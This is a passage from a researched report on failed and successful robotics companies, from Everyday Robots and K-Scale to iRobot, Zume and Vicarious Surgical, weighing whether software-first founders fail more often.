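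Some of the people and technology that remained went into Everyday Robots, a project at X, Alphabet's laboratory for long-shot inventions. Its leader, Hans Peter Brøndmo, was an internet entrepreneur who had founded an email-marketing company. In *Inside Robotics at X* (2017), Brøndmo argued that robots were tools and that building impressive robot technology was not an end in itself. According to X's *Everyday Robots*, the project's goal was an affordable robot that almost anyone could teach to help with almost anything.

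Google spent seven years and what Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) calls "a small Google fortune" developing a one-armed robot on wheels. The robot tidied researchers' desks and sorted rubbish in Google's own offices. Google never put it on sale, so its history gives no direct evidence about whether customers would have paid for it.

In WIRED in 2024, Brondmo described a long disagreement among Google's roboticists about how to make a robot do something as simple as picking up an apple. Some wanted to combine trained models with ordinary programmed instructions, because they expected that to work sooner. Others, including the Google co-founder Larry Page, wanted end-to-end learning, where a single network turns what the robot sees into movements. Page thought only this approach was ambitious enough for a project like Everyday Robots, but it proved out of reach.

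In *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), Eric Jang, a Google robotics researcher who later joined 1X, explained why progress was slow. Google's teams had spent two to three years on one skill, grasping almost any object. Jang filmed himself opening a packet of dates and counted about 14 separate skills in 36 seconds, such as adjusting his grip when it slipped and improvising when the seal wouldn't open. At that rate, developing the other 13 skills one after another would take another 26 to 39 years.

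Jang used this calculation to argue against dividing the work into separate skills, and Google's later research supports him. In 2022, its SayCan system used a language model to choose among skills that the robots had already learned. It chose the right steps for 84% of instructions in a test kitchen, and the robots completed 74%. RT-1, released at the end of that year, was a single model trained on about 130,000 recordings that 13 Everyday Robots machines had made over 17 months. The recordings covered more than 700 instructions, and RT-1 carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of new ones. Most were short jobs such as moving a can or opening a drawer, but one model had learned them all together in far less than three years each.

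97% would still have been too low for a factory. Brondmo concluded that robots would need to gather far more experience, and wrote that it would take "many, many thousands, maybe even millions of robots" before end-to-end models could do more than narrow tasks. That estimate may be too pessimistic, given Generalist's later work with recordings from wearable devices.

Accounts differ on whether Everyday Robots failed. Axios reports that Google shut the project down in February 2023, just after RT-1 appeared. Alphabet's X says the project "graduated" to Google in January, and that its hardware and ideas still support Google DeepMind's robotics research. Both accounts are defensible, because Alphabet stopped trying to make a product but kept part of the research.

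In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that can control a humanoid's whole body and adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The robots remain slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. Hausman and Levine, who both worked on RT-1, had already left to found Physical Intelligence, much as Willow's engineers left to start their own companies.

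Everyday Robots supports the view that earlier robots lacked intelligence, since its hardware worked well enough for years of research and its leader, Brondmo, blames a lack of data. But Brondmo was also arguing for more patience with robotics after Alphabet had lost patience with his project, and he feared that Silicon Valley would be too impatient to win the race to build such machines. Even if he is right, a large company's impatience looks more like a judgement about one project's slow returns than a sign of a hype cycle. Alphabet was cutting costs throughout the company in early 2023.

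OpenAI stopped its robotics work earlier, for a related reason. In 2019 its team trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand solved the cube 60% of the time from a moderate scramble and 20% of the time from the hardest ones. The team's closure became public in July 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the team, said that AI made huge progress wherever data were plentiful and that the lack of data had held robotics back.

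OpenAI stopped its robotics work because its researchers had better uses for their time. It had almost unlimited text for training language models, so robotics would have been a poor use of its staff even if robots were improving. It wasn't selling a robot, so it had no customers to disappoint. OpenAI later started a new robotics team, which suggests that it never thought the problem was hopeless.

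### K-Scale Labs

K-Scale Labs is the closest of these companies to the software-first pattern, although its founder would have disputed that. Benjamin Bolte, who had worked on Tesla's self-driving software and on AI models for robots at Meta, started K-Scale in San Francisco in 2024 with Matthew Freed as a co-founder. The startup programme Y Combinator backed the company, which promised the world's first open-source general-purpose humanoid. K-Scale's *Open-source humanoid robots for everyone* invoked the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods that depend on human ingenuity.

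Ben Bolte wrote in *Launch HN*, a July 2025 post on a programmers' forum, that humanoids were "mostly useless right now" and that he hoped to sell them to hobbyists and developers like himself. K-Scale had built its first version in about two months with 3D printers and parts from Amazon and Alibaba. Its robot at the time of the post, K-Bot, cost $8,999. Buyers who paid more would get free upgrades until the robot was fully autonomous.

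Tesla had sold its self-driving option on similar terms. Bolte defended the idea by arguing that a trained model costs nothing to copy, but K-Scale would also have had to pay for the free hardware upgrades.

He also described cases where software had replaced expensive parts. An earlier company's walking robot had needed a motion sensor that cost over $2,000, but a controller trained in simulation with deliberately unreliable readings could use a sensor not much better than the one in a phone. K-Scale left force sensors out of its robot's feet because the robot could walk in simulation without them. "I am a software guy, personally," he wrote, but he explained that he had put the hardware first so that the company would have something to sell.

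Rui Xu, K-Scale's chief operating officer, remembered it differently. Before joining, he had spent well over a decade getting consumer electronics into production at companies including Intel, Xiaomi and Amazon. In *6 lessons I learned watching a robotics startup die from the inside* (2026), he blames what he calls "Large Model Chauvinism", the belief that AI will soon be so good that the hardware can be crude.

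Xu's best example is a long debate about end stops, pieces of metal that physically prevent a joint from turning too far. Opponents argued that they added cost and weight, and that the trained controller should learn the limits. He replied that end stops are there for when the controller is wrong. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second and is right 99.99% of the time still makes a mistake about every three minutes. Most of those mistakes would be harmless, but a joint that overshoots at full power can break the robot or injure someone.

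A phone-grade sensor saves money but gives readings that are slightly wrong all the time, and the controller can learn to allow for that. Leaving out an end stop also saves money, but training can't completely replace the stop, because it is useful only when the controller has already failed.

When Xu arrived, K-Scale had no relationships with manufacturers, no agreed payment terms, no quality checks and no system for shipping. He thinks some software founders see setting up a supply chain as a minor task they can hand to someone who speaks Chinese. In his experience, it takes long negotiation to get a motor unit within tolerance instead of two millimetres out, or to pay $800 for it instead of $2,400. A humanoid may fall over if one of its motors is slightly out of specification. Colleagues liked to compare humanoids with hoverboards, which became very cheap once factories in Shenzhen mass-produced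 them, but a hoverboard's motor only has to spin.

K-Scale was also late. Xu writes that the robot was always said to be a week away from walking, and that it took months longer than anyone had expected. Engineers under pressure used AI tools to write code without properly reviewing it and fitted sensors without calibrating them, so demonstrations failed and the date slipped again. Savioke had found a better compromise between its software and hardware staff. The company agreed to build a new hardware prototype every month, and Cousins agreed to expect nothing from any of them. The fifth prototype was good enough to show to a hotel.

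By October 2025 K-Scale had reported more than 130 pre-orders worth $2 million and had delivered five robots to customers, according to Mo's *Your Personal Open-Source Humanoid Robot for $8,999*. The average order was about $15,000, well above K-Bot's base price, so many buyers had presumably paid extra for the promise of autonomy or ordered more than one robot. In November, after failing to raise its next round of funding, the company told buyers it couldn't deliver. It later released its designs for anyone to use.

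*how to think about the humanoid robotics industry*, a note sympathetic to K-Scale, takes the other side and puts "software >> hardware" in its title. It expresses surprise that Figure and its competitors would see the quality of their machines as a lasting advantage. But it also suggests that software is much easier to write for a single body, and that supporting many versions of the hardware makes the work needlessly harder. A company following this advice would have to settle its hardware early, but K-Scale was still redesigning its robot while trying to teach it to walk.

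Xu's account is persuasive on engineering, where his examples are specific and an experienced manufacturer could check his reasoning. But it is less reliable on who was responsible, because he ran operations, had reasons to want hardware staff to get more credit, and is the only insider to have described the end-stop debate in such detail. He does say that nearly everyone, including him, shared the excitement about AI and underestimated how hard walking would be, and that he should have pushed harder for realistic dates.

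Other causes are possible too. When Bolte started, the cheapest comparable humanoid cost more than $50,000. Unitree, which already knew how to manufacture robots, then released the much cheaper G1, followed in July 2025 by a smaller model from $5,900. This eroded K-Scale's price advantage. K-Scale also failed to raise money during a boom in which Figure raised $1 billion. Investors may have been putting most of their money into a few favourites, or they may have turned K-Scale down because its robot wasn't walking.

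### Dataa Robotics

Dataa Robotics, a Shanghai company formerly called CloudMinds, took the idea of a simple machine with sophisticated software further than K-Scale. Its founder, Bill Huang, had run the research institute of the telephone company China Mobile. He proposed to put most of a robot's intelligence in remote data centres, linked to the robot over a mobile network, so that the robot itself would need less computing power.

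Controlling a robot from the cloud depends on a good connection. Cousins ran into the problem at Savioke, where a robot in a lift could lose contact with the system that reported which floor it had reached. The message would arrive late, so the robot would get out on the fifth floor but register it as the third, then wait outside room 505 while the system telephoned the guest in 305. Savioke solved this by fitting a cheap barometer so that the robot could work out its height from the air pressure.

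Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years*, from November 2026, reports that Dataa couldn't establish a viable market or earn steady revenue at scale, and eventually ran out of cash. Nobody has published evidence that connections caused its failure. It had also faced political trouble in May 2020, when the US Commerce Department put CloudMinds on a list of companies that need special permission to receive American technology. The listing may have hurt its suppliers and investors as much as its customers.

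Yicai Global counts at least 29 Chinese robotics companies that have closed or gone bankrupt since 2025, and not all of them resemble Dataa. Infore Robotics, whose founder has a doctorate in mechanical engineering, reached a valuation of $500 million in ten months. It also failed to sell enough robots, and it entered liquidation in July 2026.

### Causes and disputed accounts

The table gives the best-supported cause in each case, together with the disagreements and the claims that depend on one person.

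| Project | End | Best-supported cause | Conflicts and reliance on insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Garage | Main funding stopped in 2013 | The PR2 cost too much for any job it could do, and its only backer moved on | *The Last Days of Willow Garage, Robotics Hotbed* reported a closure in January 2014, but the company told Engadget's *Robot research firm Willow Garage closes its doors* that it was still in business. Hassan blames the lack of a market yet calls robotics a software problem. |
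| Rethink Robotics | Closed in October 2018 | Springy joints made the robots imprecise, and factories put little value on flexibility | Distributors and a board member agree about the joints. The reason the Chinese buyer withdrew comes from Maeder alone. |
| Everyday Robots | Merged into Google's research in early 2023 | Learning from experience was too slow to produce a product | Axios describes a closure and X a "graduation". The account of the internal dispute comes from Brondmo. |
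| OpenAI's first robotics team | Closed by July 2021 | Too little data, and better uses for the researchers | The stated reason comes from Zaremba, who led the team. |
| K-Scale Labs | Closed in November 2025 | Late and underdeveloped hardware, then a failed funding round | Bolte said he had put hardware first, while Xu says the company neglected it. The end-stop debate and the missing supply chain come from Xu alone. |
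| Dataa Robotics | Reported as failed in November 2026 | No viable market, then a cash crisis | Yicai Global gives only a brief outside account, and US trade restrictions may also have contributed. |

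## Robots for homes, kitchens and shops

Families that buy a robot don't have the graduate students who looked after a laboratory's PR2, or an engineer to call as a factory with a Baxter did. They want the robot to work out of the box, may return it if it doesn't, and compare its price with that of a phone or a speaker. The maker has to cover parts, returns, repairs and the shop's share out of a few hundred dollars.

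### Companions

Jibo was a tabletop robot with a swivelling body and a screen for a face. It couldn't pick anything up, but its founder, the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, wanted it to be a platform for other people's programs so that it could do many different things. The Robot Report quoted her contrasting it with "niche robots that only vacuum or only clean your gutter". Her plan reflected the software-first belief that a robot's value comes from its programs, although Jibo's maker also spent heavily on the body.

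People ordered about 6,000 Jibo home robots in a 2014 crowdfunding campaign, according to The Verge Today. Fortune (2014) reported a price of $499 and delivery by the 2015 holidays. The first robots shipped in September 2017, and by then the public price was $899. The company had raised nearly $73 million in venture capital. Meanwhile, Amazon had released its Echo speaker at about a quarter of Jibo's price. Three motors let Jibo turn and lean in a lifelike way. A former employee told The Robot Report that the company had considered cheaper motors; however, movement was most of what distinguished Jibo from a speaker.

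Owners described life with Jibo in comments under The Robot Report's article. One used its timer and its morning summary of news and weather, but couldn't get it to keep a shopping list, and called it a "$1000+ paper weight". Another family put theirs in the garage because they couldn't stop it from offering them a word of the day. A buyer of the developers' edition never received the tools for writing programs. Other owners were devoted to it, including a woman whose 70-year-old husband talked to it all day. People who comment on a failing company aren't a fair sample, but even some owners who were fond of Jibo were waiting for it to learn something new. In 2018 the company laid off most of its staff while it looked for money or a buyer, and an investment firm bought its assets late that year.

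Kuri had a much richer backer, the German engineering company Bosch. Mayfield Robotics, a startup inside Bosch, unveiled the 20-inch robot in January 2017 at $699. Kuri could drive around a house, take videos, recognise faces, sing and dance, and Mayfield promised more skills later. Crowe (2018) reported in *Kuri robot canceled and operations halted at Mayfield Robotics* that the company stopped production in July 2018, refunded deposits and kept the robots it had already built. No Bosch division wanted the product, and Mayfield couldn't reach an agreement with any of the dozens of other companies it approached. It had filled only some of its orders, so there is little evidence of how families would have used Kuri after the first month.

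Anki sold far more robots than either. It made Cozmo and Vector, two palm-sized robots with expressive faces, and a toy racing game called Overdrive. By late 2018 it had sold more than 1.5 million robots, including hundreds of thousands of Cozmos, and its 2017 revenue was nearly $100 million, according to IEEE Spectrum. Vector could report the time and the weather, and New Atlas' reviewer still enjoyed its company after a few weeks. Yet Anki closed in spring 2019, after a late-stage deal with an investor fell through. It said its sales weren't enough "to support a hardware and software business" and carry it to its planned products.

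Anki's closure makes it hard to blame price alone for the failure of home robots. The company had raised over $180 million and charged only about $250, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest essay by a former student of Breazeal's. The essay gives more weight to the robots' tricks getting old. Home robots could answer one remark at a time but couldn't follow up on yesterday's conversation or connect one story with another.

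Researchers had seen this fading interest before. *Robots in the Wild* describes a nine-week classroom trial in which children were eager to play with a robot at first and then came to it less often. Children also lost interest in a dancing robot during a three-month trial. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes a fairly typical family who used their robot less after the novelty wore off, although the activities it was there to support lasted better than its jokes and dances. The jokes had helped the child bond with the robot and form a routine, but they weren't enough on their own to keep it in use.

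Embodied's Moxie, a small blue robot for children, is close to a test of whether better conversation would have saved the others. Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, was a roboticist who had worked at NASA and iRobot. Moxie went on sale in 2020 and helped children practise social skills. It later used a language model like ChatGPT's, so it could hold the open-ended conversations that Jibo couldn't. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) gives its price as $799. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute.

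Embodied removed much of the technical obstacle that the essay described and still couldn't support itself. This is some evidence that a lack of intelligence isn't the whole explanation, but it's not decisive, because Embodied's closing notice gave no sales figures and a robot that talks well still can't do housework. Someone who favours the software view could say that all four companies' robots had to compete with speakers, tablets and toys because they couldn't do physical work, which the makers of the home humanoids now on order promise their robots will do.

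All four closures came just after a funding deal failed or never came. Jibo, Mayfield and Anki also failed within about a year of one another, as one would expect in a hype cycle. But Moxie's maker closed more than five years later, when investors were bidding up humanoid companies, and Bosch had the money to continue with Kuri. HRI Podcast's *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (2021) notes that NEC and Mitsubishi, also large and experienced companies, failed to bring social robots to consumers, with Sony's robot dog Aibo probably the only exception. Nervous investors may explain why Anki closed when it did, but its more basic trouble was that it still needed their money despite $100 million in yearly sales.

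### Paying for a robot after selling it

Moxie's language model and a filter that checked its conversations for unsuitable topics both ran in a data centre. Embodied therefore had to pay for each chat, no matter how long ago the family had bought the robot.

Suppose a maker has m dollars left from the sale after building, delivering and marketing a robot, and then spends s dollars a month on servers and support for it. After T months it has earned m − sT. If m is $150 and s is $5, the profit is gone after 30 months, midway through the third year, and the maker loses money on any family that keeps using the robot after that.

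New sales can hide the problem for a while. If the company sells 10,000 of these robots a year, the sales bring in $1.5 million a year before other costs. If all the robots stay in use, by the end of the third year the servers for 30,000 robots cost $1.8 million a year, which the company must keep paying even if sales stop. These figures are illustrative, and cheaper computing would lower the bill. A monthly subscription would match income to costs, but each payment would also give the family a reason to ask whether anyone still played with the robot.

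Embodied's Moxie robot couldn't work without the company's servers. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied told customers that it couldn't reproduce the cloud services on the robot and had no money for refunds, repairs or warranties. It expected the service to stop within days, and it referred parents who were still paying in instalments to their lenders. Jibo shut down more slowly. Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* describes regular new features in the first half of 2018, followed by silence. The firm that had bought Jibo's assets kept the servers running for a time. In March 2019, it sent out an update in which the robot announced that the servers would soon be turned off, thanked its owners and danced.

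### The Roomba and iRobot's bankruptcy

The first Roomba, which iRobot launched in 2002 for about $200, vacuumed floors without an internet connection. Later models added Wi-Fi, an app and cloud features that iRobot had to pay to run, but the company also sold owners a steady supply of filters, brushes and dust bags.

Brooks thinks the Roomba was easy to sell partly because of its price and partly because it needed only an electrical socket in the house. It also did a job that comes back every week, so it stayed useful after the novelty wore off. Some owners also grew attached to it. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023) cites a six-month study of 30 households in which people began to see their Roombas as social beings, even though the robot had no face.

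iRobot sold more than two million Roombas in the first two years and over 50 million home robots in all. These figures come from Wong (2025), in *Declaration of Karian Wong in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, a sworn statement by iRobot's finance chief to a US bankruptcy court. The company filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025, when it was still a market leader. In 2024 it had held about 42% of the American market for home robots and 65% of the Japanese one.

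Competition had been shrinking iRobot's business for years. Revenue fell from a peak of nearly $1.6 billion in 2021 to $682 million in 2024. Colin Angle, the company's co-founder and former chief executive, blamed Chinese companies that could copy quickly and grow in a protected home market. *‘It’s a cage match’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported his argument and noted that one of them, Roborock, had become the world's largest robot vacuum brand. Angle has an obvious interest in blaming competitors, but he also admitted that iRobot had fallen behind in wet mopping.

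iRobot responded by cutting its prices relative to its costs and spending heavily on new features, including laser sensors for navigation. Two decades after the first Roomba had outsold vacuums that could map a room, iRobot had to pay to catch up in mapping. Wong says the changes revived demand but reduced profit margins and cash.

iRobot designed its vacuums but hired other companies to build them, chiefly Picea, a Chinese manufacturer that also reports partnerships with the rival brands Shark and Anker. Years of designing robots gave iRobot about 1,800 patents but not lower manufacturing costs than its competitors.

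Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion in August 2022. While European regulators investigated, iRobot borrowed $200 million through the investment firm Carlyle to refinance its debts and keep operating, and Amazon cut its offer to $1.4 billion. The two companies abandoned the deal in January 2024. The European Commission had feared that Amazon would make it harder for rival vacuums to reach shoppers on its site, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU action scuppers Amazon’s iRobot buy* (2024), and the US FTC had similar concerns. Amazon's site brought in about 22% of iRobot's 2024 revenue, or $150 million, judging from Wong's figures.

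Colin Angle, iRobot's co-founder, calls the blocking of Amazon's purchase of the company a tragedy that handed the consumer robot industry to someone else. The deal would have rescued iRobot's shareholders, and Amazon could have afforded years of losses. But iRobot's revenue had begun to fall before regulators intervened, and a change of owner wouldn't by itself have made a Roomba cheaper to build.

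In 2025 iRobot couldn't meet the terms of its loan, new American tariffs added more than $23 million to its costs, and another possible buyer withdrew in October. Picea bought the loan in November, when iRobot owed about $190 million on it. Under the final plan, iRobot also owed Picea about $74 million for supplies, and Picea exchanged both debts for ownership of the company. The court approved the plan on 22 January 2026, and iRobot's old shares became worthless the next day, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*. The business carried on, and iRobot said it expected no disruption to customers' vacuums.

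iRobot's robots worked, but the company failed commercially. It was late to adopt mopping and lasers, but this was a much smaller technical weakness than Baxter's inability to hit its target. A funding slump is also a poor explanation, since iRobot had been a listed company for 20 years, although high interest rates made borrowing harder. The hardware explanation fits best, but Brooks's advice about other people's supply chains doesn't cover the risk that a successful robot will soon have cheap competitors if anyone can buy the parts and hire the factory.

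### Zume's pizza

Zume, founded in California in 2015, used a robot line to assemble pizzas, replacing some of a pizzeria's kitchen staff. Its trucks were full of automatic ovens that were meant to finish baking the pizzas on the way to the customer, so that they arrived minutes after coming out of the oven.

Zume's staff still had to load the racks of unbaked pizzas into the trucks, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, which interviewed 10 current and former employees. Cheese ran across the pizzas when a truck turned or hit a bump. Zume stopped baking on the move and parked the trucks in central places, where they served as unusually expensive kitchens for pizzas delivered by car and moped.

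McKenzie argues in *Robot-cooked pizza delivered to your door?* that Zume's economics were wrong from the start. A pizza earns very little profit, so Zume had to sell enormous numbers to pay for its machinery, and its production line took up more space than a normal pizza shop. A large truck is also a wasteful way to deliver one pizza. Frozen-pizza factories already use this kind of automation, but they spread its cost over far more pizzas. Customers could also go to another pizzeria, and McKenzie found that people rated Zume's pizza as only okay, although it charged a premium.

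Zume's revenue in 2019 was well under $1 million, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's source. At $20 an order, that is fewer than 140 orders a day. In 2018, the company had forecast revenue of about $250 million for the last three months of 2020 alone, mostly from services to other food companies.

Better robot intelligence would have done little for Zume, since the cheese slid because of the roads. Its funding explains more of the failure. The chief executive, Alex Garden, came from video games, and a consultant said Garden had asked him to help prove to the Japanese investor SoftBank that Zume was thinking big enough. SoftBank invested $375 million in 2018, out of about $445 million that Zume raised in total, according to Fortune (2023). Former employees say Garden then moved from one idea to another, including special batteries for the trucks and a London double-decker bus converted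 to carry pizza. Zume stopped making pizza in January 2020, turned to compostable packaging, and closed in 2023. Its margins were thin regardless of the funding, but the money let it grow to hundreds of employees before it had found a way around them.

### Walmart's shelf scanners

Bossa Nova Robotics, a Carnegie Mellon University spinoff, made robots that were much better suited to their job. The six-foot robots drove along the aisles of Walmart stores and photographed the shelves, and the company's software identified missing products and wrong prices. Employees then refilled the shelves and corrected the prices.

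When Walmart began testing the robots, its technology chief, Jeremy King, said that people do the checking badly and don't like it (Fortune, 2017). By January 2020 the robots were in 500 stores and Walmart planned to use them in 1,000, but it ended the contract that November.

According to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, Walmart had found other methods that worked just as well, some of them simpler. In one, described in NHH's *Walmart drop robot plans*, employees collecting online orders could report empty shelves as they walked the aisles. Walmart had many more of these employees during the pandemic.

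This reduced the robot's value. Suppose it had saved a store two hours of checking a day at $15 an hour, or about $11,000 a year. Once an employee is walking past the shelves anyway, the same check takes a few seconds at a time, and the robot adds value only by catching what the employee misses. Most of that $11,000 saving could have disappeared even if Bossa Nova had made its robot more accurate.

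Sarjoun Skaff, Bossa Nova's co-founder and technology chief, told The Robot Report that the robots had excelled in more than 500 stores. He had an interest in saying so, but Walmart's reported reasons don't contradict him. The head of Walmart's American business was reportedly also worried about how shoppers would react to the robots. Skaff added that the company's software worked as well with fixed cameras as with robots. He meant this as a selling point, but it also meant that shops could use the software without the robots. Bossa Nova reportedly laid off half its staff.

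Neither a funding slump nor poor image recognition explains why Bossa Nova lost its Walmart contract. A robot that could also refill the shelves would have been much harder to replace, so supporters of the software view can still argue that Bossa Nova's machine did too little of the job. But Walmart was willing to use robots that do only one narrow job. It kept its floor-cleaning robots, which leave nothing for an employee to finish.

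## Whether software founders fail more often than others

Software money paid for Willow Garage, K-Scale's founder called himself a software guy, and Zume's chief executive came from video games. These failures don't establish that software people are unusually bad at running robot companies. Comparing failure rates would also require counting the software people who succeeded and finding out how often mechanical engineers fail.

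### The comparison nobody has made

It would be good evidence for the claim if software-first companies failed more often than hardware-first companies of the same age, with similar funding, in the same market. Age matters because a company founded in 2014 has had longer to fail than one founded in 2024. Funding matters because a company with $300 million can survive mistakes that would bankrupt one with $3 million. The market matters because a surgical robot has to satisfy medical regulators, while a pizza-making robot does not.

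No published study or dataset appears to make this comparison.

It would need a lot of companies. Suppose that 60% of hardware-first companies fail within ten years and 75% of software-first ones do, which would be a big difference. The usual formula for the number of companies needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The answer is about 150 companies of each kind. Perhaps two dozen robot companies have left histories detailed enough to classify with any confidence.

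Studies of startups in general show how someone might test whether software founders fail more often than others. *Survival of the funded* uses a large dataset, corrects for how its companies were selected, and models survival, employment and revenue separately. Modeling these separately matters more for robot companies than for most, because some of them survive for decades without making money.

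There is no count of failures by founders' background, only opinions from people who know the industry well. Sankaran and Knepper observed that the failures of the 2010s included prominent companies run by leading robotics researchers. That counts against the idea that failure is mostly a problem for outsiders from software. But if roboticists founded most robot companies, they would also have founded most of the failures, even if they failed less often than other founders.

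Andra Keay, who runs the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, emphasizes business experience. In Robohub's *Why robotics startups fail*, she says that founders have never been better educated about pitching and dividing up equity, but that they still fail on simple business fundamentals. She adds that people who have founded companies before know how to avoid many of the pitfalls. This is plausible, although Rodney Brooks had already co-founded iRobot when he started Rethink.

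### Engineers who failed

Shen Gang, the founder of Infore Robotics, has a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the Tokyo Institute of Technology. The company developed within Infore Group, which belongs to the son of the founder of Midea, the Chinese appliance maker, and affiliates of ByteDance and Meituan invested in it. It still didn't sell enough robots, and it entered liquidation in July 2026. Its creditors met in October without reaching a conclusion, according to Yicai Global. The reasons for the poor sales are unknown, so the case shows that a well-funded engineer can fail but provides little evidence of how.

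More is known about Vicarious Surgical, an American company whose shareholders voted in the same month to wind it up. Adam Sachs and Sammy Khalifa studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked at Apple, Sachs in manufacturing and Khalifa in product design. They founded Vicarious in 2014 with Barry Greene, a surgeon. Huxiu's *融资20亿，一家机器人宣布破产* (2026), a Chinese account of the closure, traces the idea to *Fantastic Voyage*, a 1966 film in which a miniaturised medical team travels inside a patient.

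Their robot was meant to enter the abdomen through a cut of less than 1.5 cm, carrying two arms and a camera, while the surgeon steered it with a virtual reality headset. Each arm had nine degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), compared with seven for the da Vinci, the dominant surgical robot. The company was hardware-first, since it expected its advantage to come from the arms.

The arms also caused much of the trouble. Huxiu says the mechanism was too complicated to make consistently. Two arms weren't enough for many operations, and surgeons were likely to tire of wearing the headset. Vicarious had planned its first clinical trial for 2024 but kept postponing it. MedTech Dive reported that in 2025 a new chief executive cancelled the trial plans and hired outside firms to do some of the design work to save money. The company never got regulatory approval. It lost $63 million in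 2024 and $50 million in 2025.

The money raised funded 12 years of work. Huxiu puts the total at about $300 million, while MedTech Dive puts it at more than $425 million.

Vicarious's progress came very late. In May 2026 Greene completed two kinds of hernia repair on a synthetic abdomen in a one-day laboratory test, with the robot running for several hours. 钟 (2026), in *又一家美国机器人公司，破产了，曾融资20亿*, adds that the company had by then cut its yearly spending from about $50 million to less than $20 million, and had only $3.7 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of March. It could find neither a buyer nor new investors.

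Vicarious also fits poorly with Sankaran and Knepper's view that robotics founders knew too little about their customers' work, because one of its founders had years of experience in keyhole surgery.

Sarcos, a Utah company, is a third example. Stephen Jacobsen, an engineering professor, founded it in 1983, and it became known for powerful machines, including a motorised suit for lifting heavy loads. It went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $1.3 billion. Two years later it stopped developing its own robots for sale and turned to AI software for other companies' machines. In 2024 it renamed itself Palladyne AI.

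Boston Dynamics is still operating but has not made money. It lost 528.4 billion won (about $390 million) in 2025, and nearly 1.7 trillion won (about $1.3 billion) from 2021 to 2025. These figures come from a shareholder's filing, reported by Reuters in *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (KSL, 2026). Almost a third of the five-year loss came in 2025, as the company prepared to manufacture its Atlas humanoid.

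Boston Dynamics' owner, the South Korean car maker Hyundai, wants a factory that can build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. In May 2026 Boston Dynamics was reportedly making four Atlas robots a month. Robert Playter ran the company for most of this period. He joined in 1994 and became chief executive in 2019, according to Wessling (2026), in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*. These losses therefore can't be blamed on a software outsider who didn't understand machines.

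Estimates of Boston Dynamics' value vary too widely to be much help in judging whether it has failed. In July 2026 Hyundai agreed to buy SoftBank's remaining stake of roughly 10%, reportedly for about 500 billion won, which would value the company at around 5 trillion won. Samsung Securities cites market estimates of 50 to 100 trillion won. The reported price may reflect an older agreement or a seller with few alternatives. Even so, a researcher who measured success by valuation could get a figure ten or twenty times larger by choosing a different source.

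### Twenty-nine closures

The closest thing to a count is Yicai Global's tally of at least 29 Chinese closures since 2025, drawn from the business databases ITjuzi and Qichacha.

It describes varied causes. Smorobot sold its pool-cleaning robots but struggled to get customers to pay on time. Wujing Dynamics reportedly stopped operating eight months after it was founded. Dataa, which ran its robots from the cloud, never found a workable market. Most of the 29 had raised several rounds from well-known investors, and their valuations had risen steadily before they failed.

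Yicai doesn't sort the companies by strategy or by their founders' training. Even if it did, comparing failure rates would require knowing what share of all Chinese robotics startups were software-first. For example, if 20 of the 29 closed companies (69%) were software-first, and 69% of all Chinese robotics startups were too, then software-first companies would have failed at the same rate as the others. Someone with access to the databases could work this out, but would have to read a great many company histories.

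### Companies that made money or sold well

The successful companies don't divide neatly by training either.

| Company | Founders' training | First job | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiva Systems | Mechanical engineering, computer science and control engineering | Carrying shelves to warehouse packers | Amazon bought it in 2012 for $775 million |
| Universal Robots | Robotics, with a computer scientist as technical head | Simple factory tasks beside people | Profitable when Teradyne bought it in 2015 for $284 million, plus a possible $65 million |
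| Intuitive Surgical | Medicine and engineering | Keyhole surgery, with a surgeon steering | Net income of about $2.3 billion on sales of $8.4 billion in 2024 |
| Unitree | Mechatronics, which combines mechanics and electronics | Four-legged robots for university laboratories | Net profit of 278 million yuan (about $41 million) on sales of 1.7 billion yuan in 2025 |
| Covariant | AI research | Picking goods in warehouses | Amazon hired its founders and licensed its models in 2024 |

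Kiva is hard to classify. Its robots were low carts that drove under a set of shelves, lifted it and took it to a person who picked out the goods. The carts navigated by reading stickers on the floor, and people stayed out of their area. Kiva's success can be credited to the clever software that directed hundreds of carts at once, or to the choice of job, since a warehouse organised around the carts required little autonomy from them. Kiva also broke Brooks's rule against asking customers to change their buildings, apparently without harm. *Three Reasons Robotics Startups Fail to Scale*, an article from the contract manufacturer Applied Engineering, says venture capitalists became more interested in robotics after Amazon bought Kiva. Few of the companies they went on to fund had robots working in such orderly places.

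Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, avoided the problem of robot intelligence by having the surgeon steer the robot throughout the operation. Unlike a warehouse, a hospital loses nothing by paying the operator, because it would pay the surgeon anyway and buys the robot for its precision inside the body. Hospitals also have to keep replacing the instruments, which gives Intuitive an income from each robot long after the sale. Embodied, by contrast, had to keep spending money on each Moxie robot after selling it.

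### How Unitree came to make a profit

Unitree is the most useful of these companies for judging whether software founders fail more often than others, because it makes the kind of robot that K-Scale tried to sell.

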